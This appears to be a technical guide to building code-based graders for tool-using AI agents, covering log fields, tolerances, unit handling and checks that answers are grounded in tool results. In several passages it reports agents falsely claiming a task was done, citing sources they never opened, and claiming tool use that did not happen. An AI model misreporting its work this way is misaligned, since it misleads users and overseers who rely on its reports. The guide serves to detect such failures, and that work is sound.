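# Programmatic graders for tool-using AI agents: computing correctness from logs and tool results

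## What does a programmatic grader read, and what does it return?

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call programs, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator, and read their results before it answers. Companies use such agents to look up figures, change bookings and write software, and developers need to measure how often the agents get things right over hundreds or thousands of runs. A programmatic grader is ordinary code that reads the record of a run, including what the tools returned, and sometimes also the state the run left behind, such as the rows of a database. It computes a verdict from these without using another model to judge the run.

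### The agent loop

The model never runs a tool itself. It only writes a request for one, and other software carries the request out. OpenAI's *function calling* guide breaks the cycle into five steps, roughly as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with descriptions of the tools it may call.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
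3. The application runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model replies with a final answer, or with another tool call, in which case the cycle goes round again.

The harness is the software around the model that parses its output, runs the tools and records what happens. It must match each result to the call that produced it. In the interface that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, every call therefore has a unique identifier, along with the tool's name and input. The harness returns the result under the same identifier, with an error flag if the tool failed.

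The following example shows one complete run. The company, Orvane, and its filing are invented. A user wants to know by what percentage Orvane's revenue grew from 2024 to 2025.

| No. | Event | Call | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | | Revenue growth of Orvane, 2024 to 2025, in per cent, to one decimal place, with a citation |
| 2 | tool call | c1 | search: "Orvane annual revenue 2024 2025" |
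| 3 | tool result | c1 | filing F-25: revenue 412.6 million (2024), 468.3 million (2025) |
| 4 | tool call | c2 | calculator: (468.3 − 412.6) / 412.6 × 100 |
| 5 | tool result | c2 | 13.4998 |
| 6 | final answer | | 13.5% [F-25] |

### Task, trial, log, end state

Most of the terms used here match those in Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task, such as the Orvane question, specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. A trial is one run of the agent on that task, and evaluators usually collect several because a model's output varies from one to the next. The log is the complete, ordered record of one trial, such as lines 1 to 6 above. Other writers call it a transcript, trace or trajectory.

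The end state is the condition of the environment once the trial is over. The Orvane agent only looks things up, so it leaves the environment unchanged, but an agent that issues refunds adds rows to a database. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the trial, and a check is one condition inside it. Many checks need a reference answer. For Orvane, that answer is 13.5. The task's designer can store it in advance or have the grader recompute it from the two figures in the filing.

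*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes the log as the observable of the experiment and grading as a function applied to it. Evaluators who find a mistake in a grader can therefore correct it and regrade the old runs without paying to run the model again.

### Why the text of the answer is not enough

In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". The run succeeds only if a reservation exists in the environment's SQL database, so a grader that reads only the message will pass an agent that never booked the flight.

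Agents often fail this way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the end state with the state the task calls for. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had done the job. Agents made this false claim in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can check the state independently.

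Those shares are approximate, since Advani found the false claims by matching patterns in closing messages (human labels agreed on 91.5% of a sample of 200). A second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't need pattern matching because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The models were older, and the figure excludes agent designs that always write "success". The rates were lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots. Three agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

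Lookup questions have a similar problem. An agent that guessed the Orvane figure and typed "[F-25]" without opening anything would produce exactly the answer on line 6. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored runs on simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools and found that for one model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, no tool ran in 94% of runs. The model wrote its tool call and final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and dropped the call. The model scored 63.4% when the grader looked for words from a stored reference in the answer, but 5.6% when the grader checked the calls and their results. The first grader was weak because the stored references described the task instead of giving the answer.

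The harness partly explains that result. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% through the model's native calling interface. A verdict on an agent always applies to the model and harness together.

### What the log has to contain

Six fields do most of the work.

| Field | In the Orvane log | What a grader cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
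| Call identifier | c1, c2 | Which result belongs to which call, once calls overlap or repeat |
| Tool name | search, calculator | Whether the agent searched at all, or used a forbidden tool |
| Arguments as executed | the query, the expression | Whether the search covered the right company and years |
| Raw result | 412.6 and 468.3; 13.4998 | Whether the figures in the answer came from the tools |
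| Error status | no errors | Whether a result is data or a failure message |
| Order or time | lines 1 to 6 | Whether the search came before the answer |

Pairing by identifier works very well if the harness writes identifiers consistently. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) processed 112 megabytes of logs from twelve real agent sessions and matched 3,669 of 3,671 call–result pairs, or 99.95%. The two exceptions were calls whose results had not arrived when the file ended. All the logs were in one framework's format, so the match rate may not hold for messier formats.

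This format repeats a message's token count on every record that belongs to the message. A program that adds up the records without removing duplicates overstates the input tokens by a factor of up to 3.49, and a token-budget check based on that total would fail runs that stayed well within budget.

"As executed" matters because the arguments a model writes can differ from those the tool receives. In one experiment, Gurram had the harness replace one argument of the first call with a wrong one after the model had written it (London became Manchester, for instance), and log both versions. The swap turned 286 correct runs into wrong ones. In 157 of those, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of the 157, the model's own version had been right. A grader with only the model's version would have found nothing wrong with those arguments. The arguments can also differ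 by accident. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) fixed a bug in its evaluation framework Inspect that had passed "unvalidated or differently converted arguments" to the tool-approval step.

The raw result is probably the field most likely to be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier but makes arguments and results opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A log with default settings can therefore show that a search happened but not what it returned. Harnesses also sometimes shorten long results. The tool record in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* has a field for how many bytes the harness cut. A grader that doesn't find 468.3 in a result needs to check that field before marking the number as made up, because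 the number may have been in the part that was cut.

To record the order of events, *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format in which every event must have an identifier, a kind and a time. A call and its finished result are separate events that share a call identifier.

For some models, Gurram had only final answers and step counts, not the steps themselves, so the grader could only compare the values in the answer with the correct ones. On 1,040 runs that allowed both methods, this answer-only version accepted 49.4% and the full version accepted 41.5%. About 80 runs therefore passed only because the answer-only version could not detect their other errors.

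### Pass, fail and no verdict

A grader needs a third result besides pass and fail, for runs that it cannot judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if the test environment breaks, marking the agent's work as wrong corrupts the evaluation, and letting it through untested corrupts the release.

Some systems don't fully separate grader errors from wrong answers. In OpenAI's *Graders*, a service the company is phasing out, a Python grader that crashes gets the label "invalid" and returns a grade of 0, but a wrong answer can also get 0. Averaging the grades without excluding the invalid ones counts bugs in the grader as failures of the agent.

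A grader may have no verdict for different reasons, which call for different repairs. The grading instructions in *CoworkerBench* (2026) allow the verdict "undecidable" when the evidence is insufficient or the rubric is vague. More runs or better logs may fix insufficient evidence, but only rewriting the check fixes a vague rubric. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering, separates a check that does not apply to the task from one that applies but lacks evidence. On the Orvane task, a refund check would not apply, while a citation check would apply but lack evidence if the search result were missing from the log.

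Evaluators disagree about how to count these runs in the final score. *StructureClaw* counts a required check with missing evidence as unsuccessful. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) does not score runs that failed because of infrastructure, and reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs, loses 10 to a server fault and sees 72 passes. The agent scores 72% under the first rule and 80% under the second, with 90% coverage.

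The second rule seems the better default, because a reader who has both the score and the coverage can work out the score under the other rule. It opens a loophole if an agent can cause its own runs to be excluded. *From Evidence to Action* closes this loophole by counting runs as failures when the agent made invalid calls or used up its budget.

### Combining checks

A run can pass some checks and fail others, and Anthropic's guide lists three ways to turn them into one result.

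The strictest rule is that every check must pass. Gurram's grader follows this rule, counting a run as correct only if the agent called the required tools, the executed arguments were right, any changes to the environment were the intended ones, and the tools' results support the values in the answer. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) applies the same rule to a comparison of the final database with a replayed reference state and, on seven tasks, to some assertions about language.

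A weighted score is the sum *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …, where each *c* is a check's result, between 0 and 1, and each *w* is that check's weight. The run passes if the sum reaches a threshold. In a mixed scheme, some checks are gates, which *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines as checks whose failure sets the whole score to zero.

How the grader combines its checks can decide the verdict. Suppose the agent had answered "13.5% [F-24]", which gives the correct number but cites a filing that the search never returned. The run fails if all checks must pass or if the citation check is a gate. It passes on a weighted score if the number has a weight of 0.7, the citation has a weight of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7.

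Partial credit is still useful. Anthropic points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but then fails to process the refund, is better than one that fails immediately, and a pass/fail grade hides the difference. OpenAI recommends smooth scores for training, where the optimiser needs a signal of which changes help. But an average can let good work on small things make up for a fatal error, which gates are meant to prevent.

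If a run must pass every check, a single failure fails the run, even when another check has no verdict. The result is undetermined when one check has no verdict and all the others pass. *CoworkerBench* is stricter and leaves the whole run without a score if even one claim is undecidable, until someone repairs the claim or grades it again.

### Code, model judges and people

Code is one of three kinds of grader. The others are a model judge, meaning a language model that someone has asked to grade the run, and a human reviewer. Anthropic's guide compares them along these lines:

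| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Lowest per run | Same log, same verdict | Conditions that someone can state exactly; tends to reject valid answers in unexpected forms |
| Model judge | Higher than code | Can vary between runs | Open-ended answers, tone, nuance |
| Human | Highest, and slow | Reviewers can disagree | Whatever an expert can assess; the standard for calibrating model judges |

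A code grader's repeatability makes scores comparable, though a grader with a bug will be wrong in the same way every time. Comparable scores are harder to get from model judges. When Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on the same runs, their agreement with the majority of three people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Advani found that model judges also took an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had finished the task.

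Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using model judges where necessary, and using people sparingly as a further check. Its sample configuration for a customer-refund task uses code to check that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy.

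## When is a numeric answer close enough to count as correct?

The user asked the Orvane agent for a percentage to one decimal place. The agent's calculator returned 13.4998, and the agent correctly rounded it to 13.5%. A grader that requires the two numbers to be equal would reject this answer. Numeric graders therefore use a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct.

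Before comparing an answer with the reference, the grader has to find the number in it and convert that number to the reference's notation and unit. Mistakes at this stage are common. Nusrat (2026) piloted *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations, on four models and traced every failure of the three strongest by hand. Four failures came from errors in the benchmark, and in three of those the grader had misread the answer's format.

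### Finding the number

Making the agent put the number in a fixed place helps. In *scBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026) tell agents that analyse gene activity in single cells to return a JSON object, a piece of text with named fields. If a numeric field contains text, the grader runs it through Python's float function, which converts "13.5" but raises an error on "13.5%" or "468.3 million". An error fails the field. The grader sorts failures into unreadable output, a missing field, a value that isn't a number, and a number outside the tolerance. All four score zero, but only the last shows that the agent got the value wrong.

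*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 textbook problems. The model writes a Python function that returns each number with its unit, and the harness runs it. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in all. It can't retry after a readable but wrong answer, so it can't use the retries to search for the right value.

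Free-text answers are harder to grade. Nusrat asks for the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the grader reads the last box in the response. If there is no box, it tries the last line that begins with "answer" or "final answer", then the last equation, then the last number anywhere. On the Orvane task, that final fallback would pick the wrong number. It would take 2025 from "Revenue grew by 13.5% from 2024 to 2025" and 25 from "13.5% [F-25]".

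Nusrat's grader also fails any answer that gives a range or a list of alternatives. Otherwise an agent could write "13.3%, 13.4% or 13.5%" and pass if any one of them was correct.

### Separators, signs and percentages

The same number can be written in many ways. Nusrat's grader joins digit groups such as "17,273", converts superscript exponents, and removes a stated uncertainty such as "± 0.2". An earlier version misgraded seven formats that models had produced, including "2.956 mm Al", where the material's name follows the unit.

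The number "1,234" is more than a thousand in English notation but less than two in German, so the task instructions have to specify which notation to use. A grader also has to recognize the different ways to express a negative number. Accountants write (55.7) for −55.7, and in "revenue fell by 13.5%" the word "fell" makes the change negative. If revenue actually grew by 13.5%, a grader that extracts only "13.5" would mark that sentence correct.

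Percentages lead to errors of a factor of 100. The answers 0.135 and 13.5% are the same quantity, but a grader that compares 0.135 with a reference of 13.4998 calculates that the answer is 99% too low. A more dangerous error occurs when the reference is a fraction, 0.134998, but the tolerance is still 0.05, which was meant as percentage points. The grader then accepts any answer from 0.085 to 0.185, or growth of 8.5% to 18.5%.

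It is safer for a grader to treat the percent sign as a unit worth 1/100, and to give a bare number the unit the task asks for, than to try both scales and accept whichever fits. The Orvane task asks for per cent, so "13.5" passes and a bare "0.135" fails. This is a little harsh, but a grader that accepted either scale would also pass "0.135%", which is a hundred times too small.

### Units

If the answer and the reference are in different units, the grader converts the answer before comparing them. Nusrat uses a Python library, pint, and Ran and colleagues use a table of conversion factors that also covers temperature scales. Skipping this step can make a correct reference look wrong. When Ran and colleagues audited another benchmark's answer keys, they first flagged 21 of its 67 problem templates, then cleared two whose keys were right but in a different unit.

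Unit conversion can also be too permissive. The gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert measures biological risk, but both are joules per kilogram, so a converter that checks only dimensions treats them as interchangeable. Nusrat's grader treats them as different quantities.

The error that a relative tolerance allows for a temperature depends on the unit. A 5% tolerance allows an error of half a degree at 10 °C, but more than 14 degrees if the same temperature is written as 283.15 K.

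### The formulas

Let *x* be the agent's number and *r* the reference. The grader specification of Workman and colleagues covers every rule below except the combined one:

- Absolute tolerance *a*: accept if |*x* − *r*| ≤ *a*.
- Relative tolerance *p*: accept if |*x* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ *p*.
- Combined: accept if |*x* − *r*| is at most the larger of *a* and *p*|*r*|, or, in another version, at most their sum.
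- One-sided: accept if *x* is at least a minimum, or at most a maximum.
- Asymmetric: accept if *r* − *a*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *r* + *a*₂, with different room below and above.

On the Orvane task, with the exact reference of 13.4998, the rules give these verdicts:

| Answer | How an agent could get it | Absolute, 0.05 points | Relative, 1% | Relative, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | correct rounding | accept | accept | accept |
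| 13.4 | cutting off the digits instead of rounding | reject | accept | accept |
| 13.3 | rounding revenue to 413 and 468 first | reject | reject | accept |
| 0.135 | reporting the fraction | reject | reject | reject |

An absolute tolerance has a unit, so its size means little without the quantity it applies to. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark on mapping gene activity within tissue, uses absolute tolerances for all 36 of its numeric tasks, ranging from ±0.02 on a normalisation task to ±6,265 on a data-filtering task. Relative tolerances are easier to reuse across large and small quantities.

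One-sided rules suit questions about direction. In one scBench task, the agent measures how strongly a treatment lowers a gene's activity, on a scale where each step of −1 is a halving. The reference is −1.25, and any answer of −1.1 or below passes. Even −10, an implausible thousandfold drop, would pass, so a lower bound would be sensible as well. Asymmetric rules are useful when legitimate answers vary mostly in one direction, as when a stricter filter can only lower a count.

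The relative formula divides by *r*, so it doesn't work when the reference is zero. Ran and colleagues switch to an absolute comparison in that case, and with their 5% setting an answer passes if |*x*| ≤ 0.05. The result then depends on the unit, so an answer of 0.04 kilometres would pass and the same distance written as 40 metres would fail, unless the grader always converts to the same unit first. Even then, 0.05 may be far too loose or too strict for the quantity, so it is better to set a separate absolute tolerance for each task whose answer is zero.

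### Two functions called isclose

Programmers often leave the comparison to a library. Python and its numerical library NumPy both have a function named isclose, and the two follow different rules:

- Python's math.isclose accepts if |*x* − *r*| is at most the larger of *a* and *p* × max(|*x*|, |*r*|). By default, *p* is 10⁻⁹ and *a* is 0.
- NumPy's numpy.isclose accepts if |*x* − *r*| ≤ *a* + *p*|*r*|, where *r* is the second argument. By default, *p* is 10⁻⁵ and *a* is 10⁻⁸.

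Suppose an evaluator sets *a* = 0.05 and *p* = 1% in both Python and NumPy, and an agent answers 13.32 because it rounded the revenue figures before using them. The answer differs from the reference by 0.18. Python rejects it because the allowed difference is the larger of 0.05 and 0.135. NumPy accepts it because the allowed difference is their sum, 0.185.

The order of the arguments matters in NumPy's `isclose`. With a 10% tolerance and a reference of 100, it accepts 111 if the reference comes first but rejects it if the reference comes second. Python's `math.isclose` scales the tolerance by the larger number, so the order doesn't matter and it accepts 111 both ways.

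A grader should always set both values explicitly, because the defaults are wrong for most graders. Both functions reject 13.5 for 13.4998. NumPy's default *a* is too large for very small quantities, so it treats 1 nanometre and 5 nanometres as equal if the program stores them in metres. Python's default is too strict when the reference is zero, because it then accepts only zero.

### Several numbers in one answer

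In AtmosCoder-Bench, 138 of the 436 problems require two or more quantities, and some require as many as fourteen. Ran and colleagues count a problem as solved only if every quantity is right. scBench follows the same rule, and so does *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), in which agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers. One of its tasks requires a median and two bounds for the position of each of three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, nine numbers in all.

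Under this rule, an agent that gets each of the fourteen numbers right 95% of the time, independently, gets all of them right only 49% of the time. This makes scores hard to compare between benchmarks that ask for different numbers of values.

Requiring every value to pass doesn't help if the individual tolerances are too wide. In one scBench task, agents report the percentages of five cell types in blood, and each must be within 5 points of the reference: 59.0 for T cells, 20.3 for B cells, 5.0 for natural killer cells, 14.8 for monocytes and 0.7 for dendritic cells. Workman and colleagues write that this rule keeps agents from ignoring rare cell types. But an agent that answers 61, 22, 0, 17 and 0 passes, even though it reports no natural killer cells or dendritic cells. A relative tolerance for the rare types would reject this answer.

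### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance must accept the result of every legitimate method and exclude the nearest mistake. For Orvane, the legitimate variation comes from rounding to one decimal place, which can change the answer by up to 0.05 points. The nearest mistakes are 13.4 and 13.3. A cruder mistake, dividing by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue, gives 11.9. An absolute tolerance of 0.05 excludes all three. The answer with the wrong denominator would pass only with a relative tolerance of about 12%.

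An answer of 13.3 might be acceptable from a person with pencil and paper, who could reasonably round the inputs first, but an agent with a calculator has no reason to round them.

In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, each astrophysics paper's authors set the tolerance for numeric answers, to allow for differences in sampling and numerical effects between equally correct programs. The authors probably know best how much their results vary, but some may set looser tolerances than others, and an outsider can't easily tell.

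For scBench, Workman and colleagues ran each analysis with several valid methods and settings, then set the tolerance from the spread of results. Tolerances are wider for tasks that let the agent choose the method than for tasks that specify it. This approach takes more work, but others can repeat the analyses to check the tolerances.

Ran and colleagues use a 5% tolerance for every answer. To see whether that was too strict, they regraded six models' answers at 10% and 20%, but only on 670 problems imported from another benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, and not on their own set.

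| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and did not change the order of the models, so most of the wrong answers must have been off by more than 20%. Some answers within 5% may also contain a mistake, which this test does not measure.

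Defective answer keys mattered much more than the tolerance. According to the audit, 19 of the 67 templates had defective answer keys, and excluding those templates raised the models' accuracy by 6 to 18 points. An evaluator who sees a surprising number of failures should check the answer keys before widening the tolerance.

Test designers can also leave the tolerance alone and choose inputs for which a mistake puts the answer well outside it. Ran and colleagues wrote 67 trap problems, each with one detail changed so that the usual method no longer applies. They kept a trap only if the usual method gave a result far outside the tolerance, and in the final set those results were off by 13% to 880%.

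### Deriving a tolerance from the inputs

Nusrat offers the most systematic procedure. MedPhysBench has ten programs that generate problems, such as how long a radiation beam must run to deliver a prescribed dose, at three levels of difficulty. Code computes the reference answers. None of the professional documents behind the calculations says how close a hand calculation must come to an exact reference, so Nusrat measured how much the answers move when someone rounds:

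1. Take 300 problems from one generator at one level.
2. Multiply every decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%, which is the largest error that rounding to four significant figures can cause. Leave whole numbers, tables and lists as they are.
3. Do this 20 times per problem and note the largest change in the answer.
4. Take the 99th percentile of these changes over the 300 problems.
5. Add the error from rounding the final answer to the precision that the problem asks for.
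6. Choose the smallest of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% that covers the sum.

Four of the ten generators show how this works out:

| Calculation | Effect of input changes | Final rounding | Sum | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam calibration | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Beam time for a treatment | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |
| Dose from an implanted source | 0.168% | 0.50% | 0.668% | 1%, widened to 2% |

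Nusrat widened the last one because the hardest problems of that kind require computing distances and rounding them along the way. The procedure changes only the inputs, so it doesn't account for this intermediate rounding.

Some decay problems ask how long a sample takes to reach a given activity. If the activity has barely fallen, a tiny change in the inputs changes the time a great deal, so decay problems need a wide tolerance. Growth rates are also sensitive to small input changes. If one Orvane revenue figure rises by 0.05% and the other falls by 0.05%, the growth rate can move from 13.50% to 13.61%, a relative change of 0.84%. Rounding to one decimal place can add another 0.37%, for a total of 1.21%. The next tolerance above that on Nusrat's list is 2%.

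That tolerance would accept 13.3. The procedure allows for rounded inputs, which made sense for MedPhysBench because the models worked without tools. A tolerance of 0.05 points is better for an agent that gets full figures from a search and passes them to a calculator.

Nusrat then tested whether the grader applied its tolerances correctly. It accepted the reference answer on all 15,000 problems tested. It accepted all 9,000 answers that Nusrat shifted from the reference by 0.9 times the tolerance, and rejected all 9,000 shifted by 1.1 times. It also accepted the same value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 cases and rejected an incompatible unit in all 8,234. These tests are easy to run, and any numeric grader should have them.

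A further test gave the same number as the answer to every problem. The best such number passed at most 8% of problems in almost every group, but it passed 29% of the hardest beam calibrations because real machines are all set to similar outputs. A score near 29% on those problems is therefore little evidence of a model's ability.

### Mistakes that a final number can't show

Some mistakes change the answer by less than the tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction or confusing two units, and wrote code that makes each one on purpose. Some apply at more than one difficulty level, which gives 180 combinations of mistake and level, and Nusrat ran each combination on 500 sets of inputs.

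The grader rejected every wrong answer in 107 of the 180 combinations. It rejected 71% to 100% of wrong answers in each of the 146 combinations whose typical effect was at least twice the tolerance, and at most 48% in each of the 26 whose typical effect was smaller than the tolerance.

Two omissions in the hardest beam calibrations always went undetected. One was the correction factor for the electrometer, the instrument that reads the radiation detector. In a published example problem, this factor is 0.9984, so leaving it out changes the dose by 0.16%, well within the 0.5% tolerance. Skipping it still breaks the calibration protocol. Mistakes can also offset each other, as two did in GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations, leaving the result within the tolerance.

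Tight tolerances catch real errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 beam-time calculations, which made those answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. All 19 failed under a 1% tolerance. The flat 5% tolerance used in AtmosCoder-Bench would have passed the ones that were less than 5% too high.

No tolerance helps if the reference answer is disputable. After the runs, Nusrat read the official report behind the radiation shielding problems and found that the problems departed from it on one point and left another unspecified. Twelve answers from six models were marked wrong although they followed the report. On the unspecified point, the report's examples give a barrier 4.8% to 27.9% thinner than the benchmark's reference. A tolerance wide enough to cover that difference would accept almost any answer, so Nusrat plans to state both points explicitly in the next version.

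And a lucky guess of 13.5 passes every comparison described here.

### Results that vary between runs

Some correct programs give a different number each time, for instance because they train a model from a random starting point. CORE-Bench, a benchmark where agents rerun the code of published papers and report the results, handles this with repeated runs. Its creators ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. With *n* runs, mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

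*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. For three runs, *t* is 4.30 and the interval reaches almost five standard deviations to each side. If the runs gave 95.9, 96.1 and 96.3, any answer from about 95.1 to 97.1 would pass. A confidence interval for the mean would be too narrow for this purpose, because the agent reports a single run and not an average.

The method is too strict when every run gives the same number. If a program gives 96.124991 in all three runs, the standard deviation is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and an agent that rounds to 96.12 fails. This is probably why the benchmark rejected 96.12, one of several faults that Anthropic describes in its guide. Adding a minimum tolerance for rounding fixes the problem. Rounding to two decimal places can change a number by up to 0.005, so a tolerance of that size accepts 96.12,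 which is off by 0.004991.

The task has to set the minimum precision. If the grader instead rounded the correct value to however many decimals the agent gave, "13%" would pass on the Orvane task, because 13.4998 rounds to 13.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 revealed the faults. In late November 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard gave the model 42% on the hard version of CORE-Bench. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in another harness, Claude Code, and Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported that it did far better, "especially after fixing a few grading errors". The final score was 95%, after people fixed these errors by scoring answers manually (*CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page).

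The leaderboard entry *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.22% with the original harness, CORE-Agent, and the entry *Claude Code* lists 77.78% with the new harness. According to the news site Aigazine, the score was 78% under automatic grading and 95% after human review. The new harness therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95%, and the corrected grading for about 17.

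Not all of the 17 points were due to rounding. Anthropic also mentions ambiguous task descriptions and random results that no one could reproduce exactly, and the scores don't separate these causes. The split also assumes that the grader didn't wrongly fail any of the original runs, but some of them probably deserved a pass too. In that case, the harness's share is smaller than 36 points.

However, a harness effect of that size is plausible. In SpatialBench, Workman and colleagues ran the same model with the same graders in two harnesses, and it scored 38.4% in a basic harness and 61.7% in their company's own.

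### Counts, identifiers and dates

Tolerances make sense for measurements and estimates, where a small difference means a small error, but not for invoice numbers. A tolerance of 1% around invoice 10482 accepts 208 other invoices, all equally wrong. The same tolerance around the year 2025 accepts every year from 2005 to 2045.

A grader should keep identifiers as text. Converting "00417" to a number drops the leading zeros, and ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion (16 digits), so two different long identifiers can become equal. The grader should convert dates to a common format before comparing them exactly, because 04/03/2025 means 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States. Times also need a time zone.

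A count has one exact answer when the task fixes the procedure. One task from Ye and colleagues asks how many stars in a given table meet four stated criteria, and the answer is 864,268. A 1% tolerance would accept an answer that is off by more than 8,600 stars. Even a difference of one can mean that the agent used "at least" where the task said "more than", and real answer checkers have accepted answers with this error.

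A count is an estimate when the task doesn't specify how to compute it. In one scBench task, the agent must count the groups of similar cells in a dataset. The reference answer is 12, but the number depends on the algorithm and its settings, so Workman and colleagues accept anything from 10 to 14.

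## How can a program tell whether the final answer matches what the tools returned?

To catch a lucky guess of 13.5%, a grader has to read the tool results in the log as well as the answer. It can then check four things:

- whether the value is correct
- whether it is grounded, meaning that it appears in the tool results or follows from them by calculation
- whether it came from the right call, with the right company and years
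- whether the agent did what its answer claims

Four variants of the Orvane run show how these come apart:

| What happened | Answer | Correct | Grounded | Right call | Did what it claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search tool returned 421.6 million for 2024 instead of 412.6 | 11.1% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent called no tool and answered from memory | 13.5% | yes | no | no call | makes no claim |
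| The agent searched for a subsidiary, whose revenue rose from 200.0 to 227.0 million | 13.5% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The agent searched correctly, never called the calculator, and wrote "I ran this through the calculator" | 13.5% | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the answer of 11.1% fails a comparison with 13.4998. It also passes if the grader computes its reference from the figures in the log, because growth from 421.6 to 468.3 is 11.1%.

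### Matching the values

A grader can check values against the log in five steps:

1. Extract the typed values from the answer, such as amounts with their units, percentages, dates and identifiers.
2. Collect the permitted values from the user's request and from the results of successful, relevant calls.
3. Add the values that the task lets the agent derive, such as sums, differences, means and unit conversions.
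4. Check that every required value is in the answer.
5. Check that every value in the answer is permitted, within the tolerance.

A run passes when the answer contains every required value and only permitted values. In set notation, this is *R* ⊆ *V* ⊆ *P*, where *R* is the set of required values, *V* the values in the answer and *P* the permitted values. Suppose the Orvane agent writes "Revenue grew by 55.7 million, or 13.5%, in 2025 [F-25]". The only required value is 13.5%, which matches the calculator's result of 13.4998 after rounding. The year is permitted because it is in the request, and the identifier because it is in the search result. No tool returned 55.7 million, but it is the difference between the two revenue figures, so it is permitted if the task permits differences.

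The types keep a grader from treating list numbering and parts of dates as figures, which is a common mistake. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number missing from the tool results. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Without the monitor, the model had got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. One cause was that the monitor counted list numbering and parts of dates as figures. It split a date such as 2025-03-04 into three numbers, which might not appear separately in the tool results.

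The 24% is uncertain because a crude word match decided which answers were wrong. But the monitor as a whole, which also stopped runs after repeated tool errors, did badly under a stricter grader too. It withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the model had got 100 of those tasks wrong, while 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

An answer can contain only values the tools returned and still be wrong. "Revenue fell from 468.3 million to 412.6 million" passes the last check because both figures are in the filing, even though the years are reversed. A grader can catch this by storing each value with its field, such as "2024 revenue: 412.6 million", but then it also has to work out which field a sentence refers to.

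The agent should be free to repeat a number from the user's request, such as the 20% in "Did revenue grow by 20%?", but the request is not evidence that the number is right.

### Derived values

Gurram accepts answers that are the mean, minimum, maximum or range of a list of results, as well as unit conversions. Without the list calculations, the share of runs judged correct would have fallen only from 46.8% to 45.0%, but the grader would have wrongly failed agents that averaged a week of temperatures.

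The Orvane task needs growth rates, but the check becomes almost useless if it accepts the growth rate between any two figures. Suppose the search returns a financial table with 40 figures. There are 1,560 possible growth rates from one figure to another, so an invented percentage has a good chance of matching one by accident. It is safer to accept only the growth rate from 2024 revenue to 2025 revenue.

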